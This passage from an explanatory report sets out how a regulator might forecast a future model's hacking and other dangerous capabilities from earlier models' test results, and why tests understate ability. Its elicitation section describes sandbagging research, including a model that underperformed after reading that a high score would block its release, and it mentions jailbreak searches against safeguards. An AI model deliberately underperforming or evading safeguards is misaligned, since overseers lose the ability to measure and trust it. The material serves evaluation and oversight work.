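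The 39% is probably too pessimistic as a general figure. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part, but they are quite usable for extrapolation once models reach the slope. At least one flat trend came from comparing models that were too similar in ability. Still, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concluded a year later that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. More encouragingly, it also reports that models trained on the same data with the same next-token error have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ.

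Some thresholds also seem to be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Most of these findings come from small models and artificial tasks, so it is hard to know how often frontier models have such thresholds. But they are reason enough not to assume that every jump would look gradual under a better measure.

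### Scoring partial progress

The easiest way to learn more from A's score of zero is to check how far each failed attempt got. With records of the attempts and a list of the task's steps, testers can score each attempt by the steps it completed. That score starts rising well before the first full success.

Suppose the predecessor completed 2.3 steps on average and A completed 4.0. According to the table, their success rates per step were 70% and 80%, a gain of 0.54 in log-odds. An equal gain from A to B would raise the rate to about 87%, which gives B a 6% to 7% chance of completing all 20 steps (0.87 to the power of 20). The regulator could then expect B to succeed in about one attempt in 15, even though both earlier models had scored zero.

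This forecast depends on the steps being about equally hard. If A succeeds at 19 of the steps 99% of the time, and at the last one 1% of the time, it will complete about 17 steps on average but finish less than 1% of its attempts. Its partial score would be high but would barely help testers predict when it will get past the last step. Testers therefore need results for each step, and a hard step that they can test separately may be a useful warning sign.

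The independence assumption can fail in the other direction. If a model notices a failed step and tries it once more, its chance of completing that step rises from 80% to 96%, provided the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Its chance of finishing all 20 steps then rises from about 1% to 44%, even though its first tries are no better. Error correction is a plausible source of sudden gains in long tasks, and a forecast based on first tries would miss it. Partial scores can also be too low, because a model may take a route that the testers did not list.

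For questions with short written answers, testers can use, instead of a list of steps, the probability that the model assigns to the correct text. Wei and colleagues did this for six emergent tasks and found that small models were improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from these gains the model size at which scores would start to rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests separating easy questions from hard ones as a further check, because averaging over both can create an apparent threshold that neither group has.

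### Sampling until something works

An ordinary test gives a model one or a few tries per question, so it can't distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such rates by letting the model keep trying until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 tries. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries.

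They combined this with the known relation between a model's size and its next-token error. If the error on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of the number of weights N, multiplying the token probabilities together gives

success rate ≈ exp(−c · N^−α)

with two constants, c and α, that they could fit to small models. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a programming benchmark, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. Such precision was partly luck, since their prediction for guessing film titles from emojis was about a fifth too high (0.31% against 0.26%). The step was also short. The larger model had only 1.6 times as many weights and used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit.

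The fine measurements also let them test the explanation based on steps. In their formula, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size. They proved that if a task consists of several steps that each follow the formula, progress on the whole task can only slow down relative to it, because the hardest step increasingly determines the overall success rate. Yet on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a prompt, progress sped up, which cannot result from multiplying the success probabilities of such steps.

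Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this idea fitted their data better, but they did not look inside the models to confirm it. If they are right, the faint signal in A could come from the slower-improving mechanism, in which case a forecast based on it would underestimate B's ability.

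The method also needs at least some successes, and on the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models had none in 100,000 tries. It does not work well where guesses are often right, since the 25% success rate from guessing on four-option questions hides any smaller signal. It suits hacking exercises better, because a model is unlikely to guess a hidden text and a computer can check each try.

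A low success rate can be dangerous in itself if an attacker can try many times. With a success rate of p per try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000. Applying this formula to an average can be badly misleading. If a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time, its average rate is about 5%. Putting 5% into the formula predicts that it will solve 99% of the problems in 100 tries each, but it will actually solve about 50%.

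Most of the uncertainty in predicting success over many tries comes from the hardest problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance that every try fails on a single problem falls exponentially with more tries. The average over many problems often improves much more slowly, along a power law, because a few very hard problems remain. One model in the study had no such tail of hard problems and did not follow the power law. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms, because the early part of the curve may follow a different law from the later part. They instead estimate the whole distribution of difficulty and spend most of their tries on the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer to the results of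 10,000 real tries per problem than those of earlier methods.

All of this assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which the model learns from its failures, such as repairing a program after reading the error message. Competent attackers would use such methods, so the formula may well understate what they could achieve with the same number of tries.

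### What a run of failures rules out

If A fails all of 100 independent tries, its success rate may still be above zero. The chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If a model fails a task about 100 times in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%. The upper limit is approximately 3 / n, where n is the number of failures in a row. A 3% rate would still produce about 300 successes in 10,000 uses. To lower the limit to one expected success in 10,000 uses, the testers would need about 30,000 tries without a success.

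The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate could well be zero. It applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used, and 100 near-copies of the same exercise provide much less evidence about hacking ability than 100 independent tests. An average can also hide a concentrated risk. A model with a 2% success rate might succeed 2% of the time against any target, or every time against 2% of targets. In the second case, an attacker who identified those targets could exploit them reliably.

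A model that succeeds 3% of the time does not succeed reliably, so under the earlier definition it lacks the capability when it gets a single try. But a simple program that runs the model 100 times and checks each result would succeed about 95% of the time. Whether 3% is reassuring therefore depends on how easily an attacker can check results and try again. Testing attack code on a copy of the target's software might take seconds, while testing laboratory instructions could take weeks.

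### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers face a similar problem when they release a model, because users will send it far more queries than the testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate how likely the worst of those queries are to produce harmful behaviour. The method starts by giving each test query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it contains a particular harmful behaviour. Two queries that the model almost always refuses might have probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000, and an ordinary test would record both as safe.

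Jones and colleagues then use only the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

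Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. The tenth highest represents the worst query in 100, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5 (from −6 to −4). On the straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Someone who found that last query and repeated it 100 times would probably get a harmful response.

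For the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, to draw out instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries for several Claude models and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they predicted the single worst query, some with only 100 test queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts that missed must therefore often have been off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared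 with 34% for the straight line.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. They forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right.

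The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test it on attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or on users who find new purposes for it, and either could produce worse queries than the line predicts. The largest samples were also small compared with the billions of queries a popular model may receive. The obstacle in these experiments was mainly the model's training to refuse, so the forecasts show how often that training will fail under heavy use, not whether a future model will have knowledge that this one lacks. They extend one model's results to more queries, which can help B's developer before release, but they do not predict B's behavior from A's results.

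### Fine-tuning an earlier model as a forecast

Testers often train a model further on a task (fine-tune it) to uncover what it can already do. Snell and colleagues instead used fine-tuning to estimate how much stronger a later model would have to be to do the task without it. They found that fine-tuned models show the same kind of jump in test scores as ordinary models, but the jump occurs in weaker models. Using more training examples moved the jump to still weaker models.

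The inputs are a set of training examples and several saved versions of an earlier model from different points in its training. Snell and colleagues describe performance as flat until next-token error L falls below some level E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

performance = floor + slope · max(E − L, 0)

They fine-tune each saved version on different amounts of data D and fit a second curve for how the position of the jump depends on D:

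E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Suppose that fine-tuning on 5,000 examples makes the jump appear in a fairly weak version of the model, while 1,000 examples require a stronger version and 300 a stronger one still. The developer can extend this trend to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and so estimate the error at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. Since error falls predictably with compute, the developer can then estimate how large a training run would reach that error.

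Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curves to versions with 3 billion weights, which performed at or near chance, and checked the predictions against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were close. They then removed the strongest versions from the fit to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they could have made it with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

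This gives useful but short notice. OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute, but only for tasks on which the small models already had some success. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the Llama 2 family would start to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta did not build a larger model trained on the same data.

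The same condition limits what the regulator could learn about B from this method. The forecast gives a level of next-token error, and it holds for models trained in much the same way as those used to fit it. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training data, the jump came at different points. Their method correctly predicted which series would improve first, but it used models from both series. If B's developer has added a lot of security training, a curve fitted to A's saved versions could put the jump much too late.

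Fine-tuning may also work less well for long tasks that combine many skills, such as most serious cyberattacks. The testers need access to train A, ideally in several saved versions, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. They also need at least a few hundred good examples of the task. For a dangerous ability, this means collecting worked examples of attacks or weapons protocols and training a model on them, which could create the ability the testers wanted to forecast. It is also unclear why the method works. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the development of a new one.

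### Reading how tasks were solved

When A and B both solve every exercise in an easy set, evaluators may still be able to tell from their transcripts which would do better on the 20-step break-in. One model may have gone straight to the flaw, while the other tried a dozen approaches that failed before finding it.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether transcripts of a model solving easy tasks can predict its performance on harder ones. It covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each period, the researchers used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They called a task easy if the three best reference models had all solved it. They tried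 to predict each target model's ability on the remaining tasks using only transcripts of easy tasks it had solved, so that the number of correct answers could not inform the prediction.

The best approach was pairwise judging, in which another language model reads two transcripts and judges which shows more ability. The researchers use the known abilities of the reference models to convert many such comparisons into a position on a scale. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for predictions from scores alone, 1.01 when a judge rated one transcript at a time, and 0.86 for predictions from simple features such as length.

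The factor of 5.3 makes the gain look larger than it is because it compares squared errors. Without squaring, the typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5. The prediction from scores alone was also very crude, since it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if there had been no progress. Extending a trend would probably have done better, but the study did not compare the judges with that method. By the study's own statistical test, pairwise judging clearly beat the crude prediction in coding and in cybersecurity, the field that matters to the regulator, but not in science or mathematics.

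The method failed most seriously when the researchers applied it to early 2025, when several developers released their first reasoning models. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for ordinary models and 6.20 for reasoning models. The judges placed every reasoning model too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Hiding the long reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error but left it far above that for ordinary models. In the main tests, the judges coped well with target models far ahead of the references, so greater ability alone doesn't explain the error. The reasoning models also worked differently, and the relation between how a transcript looked and how able the model was had changed, which is the kind of change a forecaster would most like to be warned about.

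The method is also limited by what testers can access. Without the model's written reasoning, its error was three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, and many companies do not show outsiders the full reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the crude prediction in coding for six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it always needs transcripts from the target model, so an outsider who has only A's results cannot use it to judge B. A tester who gets a few days with B could run the easy exercises and compare B's work with A's.

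## How far tests understate what a model can do

The forecast for model B started from model A's score of 40 exercises out of 100. Other testers, with better prompts and tools or a larger computing budget, might have got the same model to solve 55. Leaving aside luck and memorised answers, A's score is therefore only a lower bound on its ability. The same is true of every earlier model on a forecaster's curve, so the whole curve is probably too low. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protective measures have to go beyond what tests have shown, by an unknown margin.

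A model may score below its ability because its safety training makes it refuse the task or because a filter blocks the request. The prompt may be unclear, or may not allow the model to reason before it answers. Testers may not give the model a tool that any competent hacker would use, or may stop the run too early. A little further training on similar tasks might raise the score. The model might also be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming.

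Elicitation that goes too far teaches a model an ability instead of revealing one it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

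### Tools and prompts

One of the largest measured gaps dates from June 2024. Meta had concluded from low scores on its benchmark CyberSecEval 2, which includes attacks on small flawed programs, that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model a program's whole source code and required it to reply with a single input, without any reasoning. Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check its answer, in up to 16 steps.

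GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, mentioned earlier, was on a group of tasks involving buffer overflows, flaws that let an input spill past the memory set aside for it. The 5% came from Meta's paper, and the 71% from a single attempt per task with Naptime. With ten attempts, it scored 100%. Extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement, since twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 20%. The wording of the prompt also mattered: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 26% in twenty attempts with Naptime, and 72% after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

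The gap was much smaller on a second group of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 32% when the model had one attempt at each task, and from 32% to 55% when it had twenty. So the elicitation gap can vary with the task and the number of attempts, even for the same model and tools.

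The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 62.2% with a better set-up, is also dated. The basic set-up that Pimpale and colleagues used stopped after 50 messages. The best public set-ups often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again, and they typically let the model use more computation.

A stronger model can still depend heavily on its *scaffold*, the software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Opus was the strongest of the three Anthropic models and gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.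 Starace had predicted the opposite before running the experiment, expecting newer models to need less help.

The 28-point gap needs some caution because it leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two, and Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off.

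In February, METR (2026) found no clear gain from replacing its own general-purpose scaffolds with AI companies' coding products. It remeasured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its result.

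Time-horizon estimates are so uncertain that these measurements could easily have missed a moderate gain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The coding products are also meant mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply.

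A stronger model may no longer need the tools that earlier models used, but it may also get far more out of new ones. Anthropic gave examples of both when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only the images on the screen. In the game Slay the Spire, access to files for keeping notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the performance of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

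### Computation while the model works

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. For a long time the cap made little difference in hacking tests, because models got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this changed with models from November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. When AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens, about 8% of its tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million. The average run at the higher cap cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so plenty of attackers could afford more computation than many tests allow.

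AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the token budget affects time horizons, defined here as the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months, so an outsider relying on the smaller-budget tests could underestimate the models by about a year of progress.

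The trend also depends on the token cap. For models from the past year, it was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. An agent typically needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour and billions for one that takes a week, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

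According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept the small cap so that results would be comparable, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

Extra computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. METR's result for Opus 4.5 shows that even software tasks don't always benefit. But A's exercises are the kind on which AISI found large gains, so the regulator needs to know what budget A had.

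### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a hacking test and ten points on a mathematics test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed to express every improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call this the *compute-equivalent gain*. The calculation has four steps:

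1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score p* with the improvement, such as a new tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these questions the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. In another experiment, a small GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. The pair beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute, though producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

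Most of the post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined raised benchmark performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. The fine-tuning involved usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People who can't afford to train a leading model can therefore still make one considerably more capable.

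The measure fits into the compute-based curves described earlier, because multiplying compute by G adds b · log(G) to the log-odds. If log-odds rose by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement equivalent to 16 times as much compute would add about 1.2, which would raise a score from 33% to 62%.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and often had only two or three models to compare. They estimated the gain from combining extra training on scientific text with a vote among many answers at a factor of 12 on general science questions and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a gain on others, since a tool such as a calculator helps with only some tasks.

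### Testing elicitation on known hidden abilities

Testers who can't raise a score any further don't know whether they have reached the model's limit or used the wrong method. Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, wrote that there was no principled way to quantify how hard testers had tried. Researchers have partly solved this problem by trying their methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know.

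Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tested methods for recovering the better performance without the password. Because they could measure each model's score with the password, they knew how much of the hidden ability each method had recovered.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations of one type of problem also brought back the ability to solve other types. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. If the researchers could recognise good answers, they could often make up the difference by rewarding the model for them, but only when the demonstrations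 weren't too bad. Relying on good demonstrations would be a problem for an ability that exceeds any human's, because nobody could write them.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal hidden capabilities without demonstrations. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it can disrupt whatever is holding the performance back. In relative terms, the best noisy version of an ordinary model scored at most 14% higher than the original, while for sandbagging models the increase ranged from 18% to about tenfold.

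One of those models, Mistral Large, underperformed without being told to. The researchers had told it to do its best on a mathematics test, but it then read a note saying that a high score would prevent its release. Adding noise raised its score by about half. This shows that a model can sandbag in response to its circumstances, although the researchers had set them up in this case.

Le, Tan and Williams-King had much less success with noise. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026), they report that it failed on all eleven of their password-locked models. Their own method adjusts part of a model's internal activity to match the activity when the model is performing honestly. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in these eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning. It recovered only 44% in a locked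 Gemma model built by other researchers, and it failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal activity when a particular topic comes up. The method also requires a few examples of the model performing honestly, which testers facing real concealment may not have.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared several methods on models with different kinds of concealment. The table gives the accuracy for two common methods. The rows don't all use the same questions, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

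| Model | Five solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to underperform | 16% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | 73% | 64% |
| Mistral-instruct, password-locked | 51% | 18% |
| Mistral-base, circuit-broken | 27% | 58% |

Testers would have badly underestimated the locked Mistral model if they had only fine-tuned it, and they would have missed most of what Mistral-24B could do if they had only prompted it, so they have good reason to try several methods and take the best result. The weak result for fine-tuning on the locked model seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, possibly because Niyigaba and colleagues used only sixteen demonstrations in one of their comparisons, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

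Researchers built almost all of these hidden abilities themselves, mostly in fairly small models. Tice and colleagues point out that nobody knows how deeply sandbagging would be embedded in a model that developed it during ordinary training. The experiments also don't measure how often leading models sandbag on real tests.

How much this matters depends on the risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between setting an upper limit on what a human attacker could get out of a model and setting one on what the model might do if something in its deployment unlocked dangerous behaviour. For the attack on the water utility, testers only have to be better than the attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. If the risk is that B might act on its own, sandbagging is a more serious problem, because B could stop underperforming without anybody's help.

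### One model behind two products

Two Anthropic products show how much a deployed system's abilities can differ from those of its underlying model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the same model, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division in September, between a public Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1.

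Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests altogether, and the model made no progress. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. An outsider using the ordinary public product would get a third result, a mixture of two models' scores. If the classifiers flag a share f of the exercises, and the flagged ones are no harder than the rest, the expected score is

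f × (Opus 4.8's score) + (1 − f) × (Mythos 5's score)

Suppose that Opus would solve 30% of the exercises and Mythos 80%, and that the classifiers flag nine in ten. The outsider would record a score of 35%, which mostly measures Opus.

The public version is a much better guide to the rest of the model's abilities. More than 95% of Fable 5's early sessions never switched to Opus, and Anthropic considers its performance in those sessions effectively equal to Mythos's. An outsider could therefore use Fable's programming and mathematics scores to place Mythos on a general capability index, then use that position to estimate its hacking ability. The estimate might well be too low, because the earlier Mythos Preview was already ahead of the general trend in cyberattack.

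A low score with safeguards is also only as reliable as the safeguards. Participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many requests, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want developers to report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. They tested several models on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on dangerous requests they wrote from the same questions. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both scored 70% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judging the models' knowledge by their replies to the dangerous requests would have wrongly placed o1 far behind GPT-4o. Results from before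 the safeguards are better evidence of ability, though *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that they only approximate the worst case, because testers can't be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do.

### Correcting the forecast for B

The earlier extrapolation put B's success rate on the hacking exercises at 64%, assuming B's testers would use the same set-up as A's. To estimate what B could do with a better set-up, the regulator could assume that B would gain as much in log-odds as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on software bugs. A better set-up raised that model's success rate from 33% to 62.2%, which is a rise in log-odds from −0.71 to 0.50, or about 1.2. Adding 1.2 to B's log-odds of 0.58 gives 1.78, which is a success rate of about 86%.

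This correction assumes that better tools add the same amount to every model's log-odds. The next table applies other measured or forecast gaps to B in the same way. For the buffer-overflow tasks, it uses the scores Glazunov and Brand got when they repeated the original test, with one attempt per task.

| Source of the gap | Simple set-up | Better set-up | Shift in log-odds | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
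| Forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark | 55% | 66% | 0.5 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software bugs | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflows | 1% | 4% | 1.4 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflows | 1% | 40% | 4.2 | over 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 2% | 71% | 4.8 | over 99% |

The shift is not constant. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had the same tools, but GPT-4 Turbo gained about three times as much in log-odds. Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit fully, because it has to request the code, write a working script and run the target program without a mistake. The exact shifts for buffer overflows are unreliable because the starting scores are so close to zero. If a 1% score was really 0.5%, the shift would be 0.7 larger, which is too little to close the gap between the two GPT models.

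The small Cybench gap comes from Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026. They suspect that people had put far less work into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, which may explain why the gap is small. If so, a forecaster who took the half-point shift as typical of hacking would have underestimated models' hidden hacking ability.

If the gap changes from one model to the next, it also affects the slope of the forecast. Suppose better tools add 1.2 to A's log-odds but 0.8 to its predecessor's. The corrected scores are 69% and 36%, and extending the line gives a forecast of 90% for B. If the tools instead add 1.6 to the predecessor's log-odds, the forecast for B is 80%. AISI's results with larger budgets suggest that the gap is growing, at least for hacking. Starace's experiment shows no consistent pattern, because the benefit of the more structured scaffolds depended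 more on which company made the model than on how strong it was.

The ranking of the models is probably easier to predict than their scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. The regulator can therefore be more confident in predicting that B will beat A than in predicting by how much.

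Since A and its predecessor are available, testers could run both again with the best tools they can build and a large token budget, and fit the curve to the new scores. The regulator then wouldn't need a correction based on other models. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, ten attempts at each of the 100 exercises would cost about $10,000 per model, plus the testers' time. The forecast from the ordinary scores would still be a useful estimate of what B would do with little elicitation.

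If A's original testers had already used excellent tools, adding a correction would count the same gain twice. Outsiders can't always check this. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Academic results may need a larger correction. Starace cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 evaluation papers, which found a median gap between the published evaluations and the frontier at the time of about 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace.

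Retesting A can only measure the effect of tools and methods that exist now. Attackers will also have those invented after B's release, and B may be able to use some that A could not.

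## Reasoning from a predecessor or a similar model

The regulator would learn more about A by retesting it with better tools, but applying the result to B requires an assumption about how alike the two models are. People often leave that assumption unstated. For example, an evaluator may reason that B can write a working attack because A could, and a developer may reason that B will be safe because A did no harm in six months of public use.

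### Two arguments and their hidden premises

An argument that an ability carries over needs at least these premises:

1. A can do X.
2. Particular causes gave A this ability, such as its training data or practice on similar tasks.
3. B shares those causes.
4. Nothing in B's training has removed the ability.

The conclusion can be less certain than it seems even when each premise is likely. Suppose the regulator is sure that A can do X, 90% sure that practice on hacking tasks is the reason, 85% sure that B had as much practice, and 95% sure that nothing removed the ability afterwards. If these judgements are independent, the probability that they are all correct is about 73%. B might also have gained the ability in some other way. If there is an even chance of that, the probability that B can do X rises to about 86%.

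An argument that safety carries over needs more:

1. Testers and users who put in a given amount of effort could not get A to help with X.
2. B is no better than A at anything X requires.
3. The people who want X from B will have no better tools, prompts or budgets than those who tried with A.
4. B's safeguards work at least as well as A's, and B is no more inclined to do X unasked.

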